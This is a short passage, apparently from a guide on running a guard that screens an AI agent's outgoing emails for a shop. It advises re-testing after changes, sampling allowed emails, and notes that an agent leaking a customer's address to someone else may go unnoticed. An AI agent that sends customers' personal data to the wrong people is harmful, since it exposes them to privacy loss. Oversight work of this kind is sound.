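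Changes to the agent's model, prompt or tools, or to the wording of refusals, can alter what the agent proposes, so the comparison has to be repeated after each change. Once the guard is live, employees should keep checking a random sample of the emails it allows. Customers will complain about many of the false blocks but may never learn that the shop sent their address to somebody else.
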